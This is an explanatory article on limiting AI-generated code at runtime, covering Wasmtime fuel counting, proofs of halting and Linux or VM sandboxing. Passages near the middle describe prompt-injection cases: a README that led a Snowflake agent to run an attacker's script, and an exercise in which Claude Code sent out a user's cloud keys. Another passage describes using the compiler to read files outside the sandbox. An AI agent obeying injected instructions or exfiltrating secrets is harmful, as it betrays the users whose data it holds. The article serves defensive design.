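# Runtime resource limits for AI-generated code: instruction counting and host sandboxing

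## Why code nobody has read needs limits while it runs

A runtime resource limit caps what a program can use while it runs, such as the number of instructions it executes, the memory it holds or the time it takes. Operators of shared computers have set such limits for decades. The limits have become more pressing because language models now write programs that run seconds later, before anyone has read them. The *guest* is the untrusted program, whoever or whatever wrote it, and the *host* is the machine that runs it and that machine's trusted software. A *sandbox* is any boundary that limits what the guest can read, write, call or consume.

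### How a model comes to run code

A language model only produces text. A separate program, called the *harness*, acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

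Developers have a reason to let models run code even when the task is not programming. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven models an isolated Linux environment with three tools (a terminal, a file editor and a signal that the task is finished) and a cap on the number of turns. GPT-5's score on mathematics problems rose from 87.8 to 97.9, but the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0 to 32.5. In one chemistry task, a model installed Java, found a library online that converts chemical names into molecular structures, then installed and ran it. The unread code therefore includes whatever the model's commands download as well as what the model writes.

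Some of the harm comes from simple mistakes in the code. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, gives the example of a loop that adds text to a string forever, which ties up the processor and fills the memory until something crashes. Piao, Min and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBay*, a description of Alibaba Cloud's commercial sandbox service, list endless loops, resource leaks and commands that delete every file on the disk among the faults to expect in generated code.

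An outsider can also plant instructions in the model's input, an attack called *prompt injection*. Because the harness appends tool output to the prompt, a sentence hidden in a web page or a data file reaches the model alongside the user's request. The model may then write a program that carries out the hidden instruction, and that program may show no sign of a fault. Piao and colleagues leave resilience against prompt injection to the customer, and their service promises only to isolate the machine.

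Guest code can also be harmful on purpose. Piao and colleagues expect services that automatically grade students' code to receive submissions that try to read the system's account file, steal the answers or launch a *fork bomb*, a program that starts copies of itself until the machine can start no more. A model could write the same programs. Deliberate attacks need stronger limits than accidental faults, because even a crude limit stops an endless loop, but a hostile author looks for whatever the limit fails to cover.

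### A program that sorts a file

Suppose a user asks an assistant to alphabetize a file of names a million lines long. The model writes a short program that reads the file, sorts the lines and writes the result to a new file.

The host could run the generated program as an ordinary process. Each time the program needed a file, it would make a *system call*, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel would check the request against the permissions of the user who started the process. According to WASI's *Security* page, a process on Linux or Windows can reach anything its user can reach unless someone adds further sandboxing, so a program that needs two files would have rights over every document the user owns.

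WebAssembly, or *Wasm*, allows a program narrower access to its host. W3C's *WebAssembly Core Specification* (2022) defines it as a portable, low-level code format designed for safe and efficient execution. The core standard doesn't define how a Wasm program interacts with its surroundings. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* leaves that to the "embedder", meaning the host. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Security* documentation, the Wasm program, or guest, therefore has no raw access to system calls and can use only the functions that the host has linked to it.

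The *runtime* is the program that loads the guest and carries out its instructions. A widely used example is Wasmtime, developed by the Bytecode Alliance, an open-source group. According to *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026), a typical runtime parses the Wasm file, runs checks such as type checking, and compiles the file into machine code if it passes. The guest gets access to files, clocks, random numbers and the network through *WASI*, a standard set of functions that the host can provide.

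To run the sort, the host launches the guest with access to one directory and nothing else. The Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime-cli 2.0.0* documentation describes this option. The grant is a *capability*, a reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The guest opens the list through a *host call*, a call to a function that the host carries out on its behalf. The runtime checks that the file lies inside the permitted directory and makes the system call itself. The kernel reads the disk, and the runtime copies the bytes into the guest's *linear memory*, a continuous block of bytes in which the guest keeps its data. The guest sorts the lines there without calling anything outside. Sorting n lines takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, so a million lines take about 20 million. The guest then writes the result through another host call, for which the runtime makes another system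 call.

Working systems already look much like this. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes TOOLPRO, which compiles a model-written Rust program into Wasm and runs it in Wasmtime. The program cannot open files or network connections. It can call one host function, which takes the name of an online service, the data to send and a label that marks the call as a read or a write. The host can log or check every call.

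All of this depends on the *trusted computing base*, the code and hardware that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the sorting program, it includes the runtime, the functions the host offers, the kernel and the processor. *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022) acknowledges that the sandbox isolates guests only if the runtime is implemented correctly. The runtime's compiler alone has about 200,000 lines, which is small for a compiler.

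Much of the appeal is that the guest stays outside the trusted computing base. As *WADE* (2026) explains, the runtime checks only that a guest stays within its linear memory as a whole, and all data in that memory remains writable. A memory error can therefore corrupt the guest's own data and leave the host untouched. Willison's sandbox runs a Python interpreter inside Wasm and contains 78 lines of C that an AI coding agent wrote. Willison, who is not a C programmer, reasons that if those lines are fatally flawed, the worst outcome is that the run fails with an exception. This slightly understates the risk, because in the sorting example the user might get a wrong list and no error message.

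### Halting, and halting within N steps

We cannot reliably reject programs that would run forever before running them, because no test can correctly tell for every program whether it will halt. Strachey (1965) gave a short proof in a letter to a journal. Suppose a test T takes any program R and always returns true if R would halt and false if R would run forever. Now write a program P that enters an endless loop if T(P) is true and stops if T(P) is false. T is wrong about P in both cases, so no such T can exist.

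This is the *halting problem*, and textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Lucas, in *The origins of the halting problem*, partly supports a different history, in which the name and apparently the first statement come from a 1958 book by the logician Martin Davis. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that Turing did prove closely related results, including that no general method can tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Turing told Strachey the proof in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey soon forgot the details.

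The theorem rules out only a test that is right about every program, so a test can still give correct answers for many programs and return "unknown" for the rest. Such a test can easily handle a competently written sorting function.

Counting steps is enough to determine something narrower, whether a program halts within N steps. We run the program, count each step, and stop at N if it is still running. This takes at most N steps, and the same counter enforces the limit. Strachey's trick fails here. A program P could test whether P itself halts within N steps and then do the opposite, but the test has to follow P for N steps, so P has already used up its N steps when the test returns. The test returns "no" and P then halts, but the result is still correct because P took more than N steps.

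When a counter cuts off a guest, the host can't tell whether the guest would have finished one step later. In principle, the host could set N high enough to be sure. A guest with n bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ⁿ distinct states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. But this limit is too high to be practical, since a guest with 100 bits of memory, running a billion steps a second, could take 40 trillion years to reach it.

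Any practical N is therefore a guess about how much work a legitimate program needs. Willison set his default at 20 million units of *fuel*, Wasmtime's budget for executed instructions, and says he is not confident in the figure. Sorting a million lines takes about 20 million comparisons, and each comparison takes several instructions, so this budget would probably stop a correct sorting program before it finished.

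### What a guest consumes and what it touches

The sorting program uses processor time to compare lines and memory to hold them. Its output takes up disk space, and its reads and writes take disk bandwidth from everything else on the machine. Other guests might flood the network or start so many processes that the host cannot start any more.

They can also cost money by calling paid services or running up a cloud bill. The loop around the guest adds to the cost because each pass makes another paid query to the model, with the whole history attached. If each pass adds k tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), n passes send k·n(n+1)/2 tokens in total, so 100 passes that each add 1,000 tokens send about five million. Bolin notes that caching the repeated text makes the cost of running the model grow linearly instead of quadratically.

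A guest's access to files, secrets such as passwords and access keys, and other reachable machines is a separate concern from its use of memory and processor time. Willison lists them separately in his requirements for a sandbox, with memory and processor limits in one item and control of files and of the network in others.

Code nobody has read needs limits on both what it can access and how much computing it can do, as two bad versions of a sorting program show. In one, a bug makes the sort loop forever. The program touches only the directory it was meant to, so tighter file permissions would not stop it. Even a Wasm guest with no host functions can occupy a processor indefinitely and, with the usual 32-bit addresses, fill four gigabytes of memory unless the host sets a lower cap. In the other version, the program reads the user's private login key and sends it to a stranger. The key is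 only a few kilobytes long, so stealing it takes far less work than the sort, and any budget large enough for the sort also allows the theft.

In the newer component format that WASI describes, each kind of access is a separate import, so anyone can tell from the binary, before running it, which kinds a guest could use. There is no comparable way to tell how many steps an arbitrary program will take.

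Access limits and resource limits overlap at the host call, because a function that gives the guest access to something can also let it consume resources. *Security model*, the documentation of a small library that runs Wasm guests from Erlang programs, describes host functions as the real attack surface. The library's limits apply only to the guest, so they don't stop a host function from reading any file, allocating unlimited memory or blocking forever. Similarly, Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own guardrails.

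### Four views

Engineers and researchers take four views of how to bound such code, and a real system can combine them.

- The runtime should count the guest's own instructions and stop it when its fuel runs out.
- The host should confine the guest from outside, with containers or virtual machines that cap what it takes and restrict its system calls, whatever language it is written in.
- A checker should prove a limit from the code before the program runs, and refuse any program for which it finds no proof.
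- A limit on one run does not settle what the system does, because the model can read the output and start another run.

They disagree about whether to stop a run by instruction count or by clock, and about whether an instruction count limits the resources the machine uses, since the guest can execute a few instructions to make a host call that requires a long disk read. They also disagree about how far the boundary can be trusted, since every boundary has a trusted computing base and some are far larger than others. Another disagreement is whether limiting each run limits the system as a whole, since a thousand runs of the sorting program, each within its limits, can still fill a disk.

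## First view: count the program's own instructions

The first view is that the runtime should count the instructions a guest executes and stop the guest at a set limit. Its supporters worry most about unbounded work, such as an endless loop or a search that takes exponentially longer as its input grows. They argue that a time limit restricts only how long the user waits. A program's instruction count is the same on a busy machine as on an idle one, whereas a ten-second limit might stop a correct sorting program on the busy machine and let an endless loop run at full speed for all ten seconds on the idle one.

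### An agent that can run only WebAssembly

A prototype coding agent from 2026 applies this view to every program its model writes. Most coding agents run the model's commands through a *shell*, a program that can start any other program and reach any file its user can. The prototype has no shell. Its model can read, write and edit files, but to run anything it must write a Rust program, compile it into a Wasm program, called a *module*, and run the module in Wasmtime. Two other tools let the model search the public index of Rust libraries and download a library's source code without building it.

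In one demonstration, the model wrote a program that sorts the lines of a file in reverse order, compiled it, and ran it with access to a single directory. In another, the model downloaded a library for reading JSON, a common data format. It saw from the source code that the library needed an experimental version of the compiler, so it switched to another library.

Each run gets 20 billion units of fuel by default, a thousand times Willison's figure. For the million-line sort, this allows about 1,000 units per comparison, which should be plenty. When a guest uses up its fuel, Wasmtime raises a *trap*, which stops the run immediately and prevents it from resuming. The prototype's designer tested this by running an endless loop with one billion units, and Wasmtime stopped it with an out-of-fuel error.

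The design also produces a log that shows which directories a run could have changed. To give a guest access to files, the model has to list the directories in its tool call, and the harness records every tool call. A shell command doesn't provide a complete list, because it can start other programs that change files not named in the command. A supervising program could also reject any request for a directory outside the project without analyzing the Rust code.

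The compiler is a weak point because it runs outside the sandbox and the fuel budget doesn't cover it. Rust evaluates some functions during compilation, so a source file could keep the compiler running forever if it put an endless loop in such a function and turned off the compiler's check for long evaluations. A source file can also make the compiler copy the contents of another file into the finished program. The model could use this to read a private key stored outside every directory in the log. Running the compiler in its own sandbox with a time limit would deal with both problems.

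The prototype also cannot build Rust libraries that run their own scripts during compilation, as many popular ones do. It works smoothly with small libraries that have no dependencies.

### How the compiler inserts the counter

Wasmtime's compiler builds the counting into the guest's machine code. A 2025 copy of Wasmtime's *func environ.rs*, part of the compiler's source code, shows how this works:

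1. As the compiler translates a function, it keeps a running total of the cost of the instructions it has passed. The total starts at 1, so even an empty function costs something.
2. When it reaches a place where execution might branch, such as a jump, a loop or a call, it inserts a machine instruction that adds the total to the guest's fuel counter. It then resets the total to zero. Thirty ordinary instructions in a row therefore need only one addition.
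3. At the start of every function and at the head of every loop, it inserts a check. If the guest has spent its budget, the check calls a routine in the runtime that stops or pauses the guest.

The counter starts at minus the budget and counts upward, so each check only has to test whether the counter has reached zero. Each function works on its own copy of the counter. It saves the copy before it calls another function and reloads it afterwards, so one count covers the whole program.

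In *Feature request*, Dayal (2025) asked Wasmtime's developers to add up fuel use in batches instead of one instruction at a time. The maintainer Alex Crichton replied that he believed Wasmtime already did so. Another participant in the discussion explained that the compiled code updates the counter directly and calls the host only when the fuel runs out (Bytecode Alliance, 2025). Counting still slows the guest down more than checking a clock does.

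Batching makes the count slightly inexact when a guest crashes. If a guest divides by zero halfway through a straight stretch of code, it never reaches the addition at the end of that stretch, so the counter misses the instructions that ran just before the crash. According to a comment in Wasmtime's source, a figure close to the true amount is good enough.

Wasmtime has a second compiler, Winch, which translates code faster but optimizes it less. According to Wasmtime's *winch_codegen/codegen/mod.rs*, Winch also starts each function's total at 1 and checks the fuel at the start of the function.

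The method can work without help from the runtime. One tool, whose source code is on Searchfox, adds a fuel counter to the Wasm module itself. The rewritten module subtracts one unit at the start of each function and at each loop head, and traps when none are left, so it counts calls and passes through loops instead of instructions. According to comments in an older copy on Searchfox, the checks at function starts catch infinite recursion, and those at loop heads catch infinite loops.

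### A countdown with a budget of 10,000

Wasmtime's tests show exactly how many units small functions use. Each test runs a function with the largest budget that a 64-bit number can hold, then subtracts what remains to find how much it used. An empty function uses 1 unit. A function that produces a constant and then drops it uses 2, 1 for entering the function and 1 for the constant, because the drop adds nothing. Wrapping code in a block, which only groups instructions, also adds nothing. Neither do six constants placed after a return instruction, since they never run.

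One of the tests counts down from ten to zero. Wasm instructions pass values to each other on a stack, and each turn of the loop takes five instructions:

| Instruction | Effect | Units |
|---|---|---|
| `local.get` | puts the current count on the stack | 1 |
| `i32.const` | puts the number 1 on the stack | 1 |
| `i32.sub` | subtracts 1 from the count | 1 |
| `local.tee` | saves the new count and keeps a copy on the stack | 1 |
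| `br_if` | jumps back to the loop head if the count is not zero | 1 |

The expected total in the test is 53 units of fuel: 1 for entering the function, 2 for setting the count to ten, and 50 for ten turns of the loop. This matches the fuel values in Wasmtime's settings file. Eight kinds of instruction use no fuel: `nop`, `drop`, and six that mark or leave a section of code. Every other instruction uses at least 1 unit. People often describe fuel as one unit per instruction, which is nearly right.

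If the caller supplies the starting number, the guest doesn't need the two instructions that set it, and after k turns it has used 1 + 5k units. A budget of 10,000 units then allows 1,999 full turns, because they use 9,996 units and one more would bring the total to 10,001.

Wasmtime lets the guest complete 2,000 turns. When the guest reaches the loop head after 1,999 turns, the counter is at 9,996 units, still below the budget, so the guest continues. At the next check the counter is at 10,001, and Wasmtime stops the guest if it is still looping. A countdown from 2,001 therefore fails. A countdown from 2,000 succeeds because the guest leaves the loop on its last turn and returns without passing another check, even though it finishes one unit over budget.

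Wasmtime's tests include a smaller example of the same effect. A function that uses 4 units runs repeatedly on a budget of 6. The first call leaves 2 units. The second call needs 4 but still finishes, and the balance then reads zero. The third call fails. A check also stops a guest that has used exactly its budget, so a budget of 1 isn't enough to run even an empty function that uses 1 unit.

The countdown also has a realistic bug. If the caller passes zero, the first subtraction wraps around to the largest 32-bit number, and the loop takes 4,294,967,296 turns to get back to zero, using about 21.5 billion units. With the prototype agent's default limit of 20 billion, Wasmtime would stop the guest about 93 percent of the way through, and the host would get the same error as for a loop that never ends.

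### Setting the prices

Some Wasm instructions take much longer to run than others, so some hosts want to deduct more fuel for them. fuzing (2025), in *Fine grain control over fuel cons*, asked for this because their team was moving from Wasmer, another Wasm runtime, where it already deducted more for slow instructions. A maintainer was open to the idea but asked how exact the count had to be at every step, because a more exact count limits how much the compiler can batch its additions to it.

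Wasmtime now lets the host set a weight from 0 to 255 for each kind of instruction. One of its tests runs a function that adds a pair of 32-bit numbers and a pair of 64-bit numbers. With the default weights, the function would count as 7 units. The test sets higher weights, including 23 units for a 32-bit addition and 128 for a 64-bit one, which raise the count to 314. It is harder to determine whether any set of weights can match the resources the machine actually uses.

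A fixed amount of fuel doesn't suit an instruction whose work depends on a number the guest supplies. A single `memory.copy` can copy one byte or a billion, so Wasmtime deducts 1 unit for the instruction and, by default, 1 more for each byte copied. When the guest grows its memory, Wasmtime deducts fuel by the *page* (normally 64 KiB). In one of Wasmtime's tests, the guest requests an array of 67 million elements with 10,000 units of fuel and runs out. *Test/adjust fuel consumption in bulk* (alexcrichton, 2026) extended such tests to all the bulk instructions.

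### Why the guest must stop

Fuel is attractive mainly because it guarantees that every guest program stops, even one written by a hostile author, and the proof is short.

A program has a finite number of instructions, so a guest that runs forever has to repeat some of them forever. Wasm has no instruction that jumps to an arbitrary address, so the guest can repeat an instruction only by jumping back to the head of a loop or by calling a function. At the default prices, a jump costs 1 unit, and a call costs 1 unit plus 1 for entering the function. Each leads directly to a check. A guest that ran forever would have to jump back or call infinitely often, so its counter would eventually reach the budget, and the next check would stop it.

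Checks are necessary at both loop heads and function starts. One of Wasmtime's tests contains 17 short functions with no loops or recursion. The first function calls the second twice, the second calls the third twice, and so on, so the last would run 65,536 times. Each added function doubles that number, so with 40 more the program would run for years, even at a billion calls a second. Checks at loop heads alone would never stop the test, but the checks at function starts stop it within its budget of 10,000 units.

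A guest can exceed its budget only by a limited amount. Let B be the budget and L the most units the guest can use between two checks. When the guest passes its last check, it has used at most B − 1 units, and it can use at most L more before it finishes or reaches the check that stops it. Its total is therefore at most B − 1 + L. For the countdown, L is 5, so the guest can use at most 10,004 units, and it actually used 10,001.

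An author can deliberately make L much larger than this. A million additions in a row form a single stretch with no check. Returning from a function doesn't trigger a check either, so a guest could nest thousands of calls, use up its budget in the innermost one, and then run the rest of every waiting function as the calls return.

This overrun is finite because the *stack*, the memory that tracks unfinished calls, has a size limit. Wasmtime's *Struct Config* gives a default of 512 KiB and describes the limit as approximate. If each unfinished call takes 32 bytes, about 16,000 can be unfinished at once, and if each still has 10,000 instructions to run, the guest can exceed its budget by about 160 million units. That is less than 1 percent of the prototype agent's budget but eight times Willison's.

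The proof requires every repetition to use at least one unit of the budget. The default instruction weights ensure this, but custom weights might not. If a host sets the weight of a jump to zero, a loop containing only a jump back to its own start uses no units, and the guest can run forever on any budget. Hosts that set their own weights should therefore never set a jump's weight to zero. The instructions that have zero weight by default are safe because every repetition still includes a jump or a call.

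The proof also covers only the guest's own instructions. A guest that calls the host to wait for a network reply executes no instructions while it waits, so it uses no fuel. According to Wasmtime's documentation, fuel doesn't help in this case. Parsons (2022) asked in the discussion *Fuel and async execution* how fuel treats host functions. A contributor replied that the call uses only one unit of the guest's fuel unless the host function itself deducts fuel. Crichton added that whoever embeds Wasmtime must make sure that host functions return in reasonable time. Wasmtime's tests confirm that a host function can read and change the guest's remaining fuel, so a host can deduct fuel for a slow operation.

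Finally, the runtime has to insert every addition and check correctly, and a flaw in Wasmtime's fuel accounting in 2026 showed that it doesn't always do so.

### Getting the same count on every machine

According to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, a program given the same amount of fuel always stops at the same place, unless it finishes first or something else changes its behavior. The compiler works out fuel use from the Wasm instructions before translating them for a particular processor, so the processor's speed and model don't affect where the program stops, and neither do other programs on the machine.

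The guest must still execute the same instructions each time. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* lists several things that can prevent this, and the host has to control each of them:

- **Input.** The files the guest reads and the results of its host calls must be identical. A sort of a shuffled file can take more comparisons than a sort of a file already in order.
- **Clock.** A guest that repeats some work until a second has passed will do more of it on a faster machine. The host can supply an artificial clock instead.
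- **Random numbers.** Some sorting programs choose at random which line to compare the others with, so the number of comparisons changes from run to run. The host can supply the same "random" numbers every time.
- **Memory growth.** When a guest asks for more memory, the request may succeed on one machine and fail on another with less to spare. The guest then takes a different path. The host can avoid this by reserving all the memory before the run starts.
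- **Arithmetic.** Some calculations, such as zero divided by zero, produce a special value called *NaN* ("not a number"), which has many possible bit patterns. A guest can inspect the bits and act on them. A newer group of instructions, called relaxed SIMD, can also give different results on different processors. Wasmtime has settings that make both consistent, at some cost in speed.

The count can also change between versions of Wasmtime. In the 2022 discussion that Parsons started, a contributor wrote that it should stay the same, but a maintainer reviewing alexcrichton's 2026 changes to bulk instructions noted that the project had never guaranteed what one unit of fuel means and was free to change it. Those changes adjusted how some bulk instructions use fuel, so a guest that uses those instructions can get different counts before and after an update.

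Crabbox, a small software project, plans to use fuel as a measurement. Its documentation fixes the exact module, the version and settings of Wasmtime, the contents of the files, and every result the guest gets from WASI. The guest has no network access or directories, and it gets a fixed sequence of random bytes and a scripted clock. The project reports its results only in fuel, not in instructions or seconds.

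Most users of a coding agent don't need such strict control, but they still benefit from a repeatable count. If a guest runs out of fuel on a server, a developer can reproduce the stop on a laptop. A repeatable count also makes it easier to choose a budget. The developer can run a correct sorting program on 10,000 lines and measure the fuel it uses. By the n log₂ n estimate, a million lines should take about 150 times as much fuel, and doubling that amount gives a budget with some margin. This works only when the developer knows what kind of job to expect, which is often not the case with a general-purpose agent.

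### Why a blockchain needs identical counts

Blockchains depend much more heavily on identical counts. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, runs programs called smart contracts and calls its version of fuel *gas*. Each operation uses some gas, for example 3 units for an addition and 5 for a multiplication, and writing to permanent storage can use thousands. Users set a limit on the gas a contract may use and pay for what it consumes. The fee discourages people from wasting the network's computing power, and the limit stops endless loops.

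Thousands of separately owned machines keep copies of Ethereum's records. Each machine that checks new transactions runs the contracts itself and must get the same result as the others. If a contract that transfers money had a limit of 100,000 gas, and one machine counted 99,999 while another counted 100,001, the first would record the transfer and the second a failure. Their records would then show different owners for the money, and every later transaction that depended on the transfer would add to the discrepancy.

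Ethereum can't use a time limit because every machine must get the same result, and a fast machine would finish contracts that a slow one cut off. Gas prices must also match across machines, so they are part of the network's rules, and Ethereum's developers can change them only through an upgrade that the whole network adopts together. Wasmtime's developers can change the meaning of a unit at any time, because a typical host doesn't need its counts to match those of other machines.

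### Stopping or pausing

The idea of giving a program fuel is much older than either system. In 1984, Christopher Haynes and Daniel Friedman described *engines* for the programming language Scheme. An engine contains an unfinished computation. To run an engine, a program gives it some fuel, measured in ticks, and two procedures. If the computation finishes, the engine passes the result and any unused ticks to the first procedure. If the fuel runs out, the engine passes the second procedure a new engine containing the rest of the computation, which the program can run later with more fuel.

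Engines let a program share a processor among several computations. The program could keep a queue of engines, give each one 1,000 ticks in turn, and put the unfinished ones at the back, so no single computation could hold up the others.

Wasmtime offers the same choice. According to its documentation, when a guest runs out of fuel, the host can have the runtime trap it, which ends the run for good, or pause it and decide later whether to continue. A trap is simpler, and it suits an agent whose harness can return the error to the model so that it can write a better program. However, a trap discards the guest's unfinished work, so if a correct sort runs out of fuel just before the end, the user has to start again with a larger budget.

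Pausing avoids this waste and lets many guests share a processor fairly. In a discussion about limiting how much a guest may run over time, a Wasmtime developer advised giving the guest only as much fuel as the host will let it use without interruption (Bytecode Alliance, 2026). Each time the fuel runs out, the host can check its limits and decide what to do next.

If a host always grants more fuel, an endless loop can run forever in short turns, so Wasmtime's documentation recommends a time limit on the whole run. The host could instead limit the number of turns. For example, 200 turns of 100 million units each give the guest the same 20 billion units as the prototype agent's default, and other guests can run between turns. A paused guest still holds its memory, so a host that pauses many guests at once also needs a limit on memory.

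## Second view: confine the program from outside, at the host

The second view is that the host should confine the guest from outside, whatever language the guest is written in. Its supporters point out that coding agents call compilers, package managers, version control and test suites. Most of these, like the Rust compiler in the Wasm-only agent, are existing programs for ordinary operating systems and have no fuel counter. They also start other programs, fill memory and write temporary files, which a counter inside one runtime doesn't measure. The kernel can limit all of this, because a process needs the kernel to start a child, get more memory or open a file.

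### Why not check the commands instead?

A harness that inspects each command and refuses the dangerous ones can miss some. Willison, in *58 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, describes how this happened with an agent from the data company Snowflake. The agent ran `cat`, a command that prints text, without asking the user. An attacker hid an instruction in a project's README file that led the agent to run a `cat` command whose input came from a script on the attacker's server. The shell downloaded and ran the script to produce that input. Willison prefers to assume that a command may do anything its process is allowed to do, and to restrict the process.

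Asking the user each time works poorly too. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. *How we contain Claude across products* also describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud access keys and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter looking for suspicious instructions in web pages or files would have missed it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack. This is a company's account of its own product, but the result is unfavorable to its model, which makes it easier to believe.

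An attacker who takes over the code that processes an agent's input can also bypass any check inside the agent that runs at the same privilege level. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that manage a user's files, email and accounts, and all four enforced their file rules this way. Operating systems avoid this weakness by putting such checks in the kernel, where an ordinary process can't change them.

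*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) takes the argument furthest by designing every limit on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. The paper supports this design only with reasoning and reports no measurements.

### The folders and functions a Wasm guest receives

Wasm has the narrowest boundary, since a guest can use only the functions that the host links to it. For files, WASI uses *preopened folders*. The host opens a folder before the guest starts and gives the guest a handle to it. To open any file, the guest must supply a handle and a path relative to that folder, and the runtime rejects any path that leads outside the folder. A guest with a handle only to a project folder therefore can't open a private key stored elsewhere.

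The host has to follow symbolic links, which redirect one path to another, before it checks whether access is permitted. If it checks the path first, a link inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside it. Anthropic warns of this mistake in connection with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work.

To run the file sort, the host could give the guest a read-only folder, a writable folder and no network access. The host also needs to limit what the guest prints, because some terminals treat certain character sequences as commands, which can write files or insert text as if the user had typed it. According to the Bytecode Alliance, Wasmtime therefore replaces those sequences with harmless ones when a guest prints to a terminal.

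The host still has to trust the runtime, the linked functions and the kernel. The overhead is low. Wasm's designers reported in 2017 that nearly all the numerical programs they tested took less than twice as long in Wasm as in native code, and seven were within 10 percent of native speed. Wasmtime's developers reported in 2022 that they had cut the time to start a large precompiled module to about 5 microseconds. The main drawback is that the guest has to be a Wasm program, and most existing tools aren't.

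### Caps on processor time, memory and processes

Linux can limit ordinary programs too. Its older limits, such as 30 seconds of processor time or 256 MiB of memory, apply mostly to single processes. A guest can get around them by starting more processes, because each child gets its own allowance. For example, sixteen processes with 256 MiB each can hold 4 GiB in total.

A *cgroup*, short for control group, applies one cap to a whole group of processes. Every child starts in its parent's cgroup, and a guest without administrator rights can't leave it.

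A cgroup's processor quota limits how much processor time a guest can use in each period. If the quota is 50 milliseconds in every 100, the kernel pauses all the guest's processes once they have together used 50 ms, and they stay paused until the next period. Time on every core counts toward the quota, so a guest with four busy threads on four cores uses it up in 12.5 ms and then waits 87.5 ms.

If the host also stops the guest after 60 seconds, the run contains 600 periods, and the guest can use at most 600 × 50 ms = 30 processor-seconds. In general, a quota of q in every period p, with a timeout of T, allows at most T × q/p of processor time. The kernel distributes the quota to the cores in small slices, so the real total can differ by a few milliseconds. On a busy machine, the guest may get less than its quota.

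The host has to enforce the timeout because the cgroup doesn't supply one. It has to set a timer and kill every process in the group when the timer expires. If it kills only the process it started, any child processes in the background keep running.

For the million-line sort, suppose the program is in Python and needs two seconds of processor time. The names take up about 15 MB on disk and roughly 80 MB in memory, because Python stores extra information with each piece of text. The host could set these limits:

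| Resource | Limit | Correct sort | Faulty or hostile program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 50 ms in every 100 ms | takes about 4 seconds instead of 2 | an endless loop takes half of one core |
| Elapsed time | 60 seconds | finishes | the host kills the whole group |
| Memory | 256 MiB | needs about 80 MB | the kernel kills a program that keeps adding text |
| Processes | 16 | needs 1 | a fork bomb can't start a seventeenth |
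| Disk space | 512 MiB | writes about 15 MB | further writes fail |

The process cap also counts threads, so a compiler that uses many threads would need a higher cap. A cgroup can limit how fast a guest reads and writes but not how much disk space it fills, so the disk limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a file system quota.

Cgroups add very little overhead, since the kernel already tracks these resources. However, they don't restrict what the guest can access. It can still make any system call to the same kernel that serves every other program, so the whole kernel must still be trusted. Some work the kernel does for a guest also isn't counted toward its quota.

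### Namespaces, system-call filters and file rules

A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own view of part of the machine. With its own file namespace, a guest can access only the folders the host has placed there. With its own process namespace, it can't find or stop programs outside it. In a network namespace with no connections, it can't reach the internet. An ordinary container is mostly a set of processes with their own namespaces and a cgroup. In the sorting example, the host could build a file namespace with only Python, the input folder and the output folder, so the guest couldn't reach the user's private key.

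The guest can still make hundreds of different system calls, each of which runs code in the shared kernel. *Seccomp*, a Linux feature, lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. A sorting program has to open files and allocate memory, but the filter can block calls that load drivers or inspect other programs, because sorting never needs them.

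A seccomp filter can block a program from opening files altogether, but it can't block it from opening one particular file. The filter receives only the system call's number and the values passed with it, and a file name is passed as the memory address where the name is stored.

*Landlock*, part of Linux since 2021, lets a process list folders and what it may do in each, and the kernel blocks file access outside the list. Landlock and seccomp both work without administrator rights. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and no process can loosen them later, so a trusted launcher can restrict itself and then start the guest.

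Programs start quickly under these restrictions because no second operating system has to boot. The guest still shares the host's kernel. Seccomp reduces how much kernel code the guest can reach, but as Podala Narasimha points out, a single kernel vulnerability can be enough to escape from a container.

### Giving the guest another kernel

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the guest and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program. When the sorting program makes a Linux system call, such as one to open its input file, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it, using only a limited set of the host kernel's own calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor's kernel gains control of a process that seccomp and namespaces still confine. To reach the rest of the machine, the attacker also needs a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses.

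The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls. *The True Cost of Containing*, a 2019 study by researchers outside Google, found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and large downloads took 2.8 times as long. In one configuration, opening and closing a file took 216 times as long. Google has since rewritten much of the code involved, so these figures are a better guide to which operations slow down most than to how much they slow down today. The sort would hardly slow down, because it opens two files and does most of its work without system calls. Building a large project would slow down much more, because it opens thousands of small files.

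A *microVM* is a small virtual machine that starts fast and runs one workload. It has its own complete kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. If the workload crashes this kernel, only the microVM stops. A program called a *monitor* imitates the microVM's disk and network card. The host's security still depends on the processor, the monitor, and the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines.

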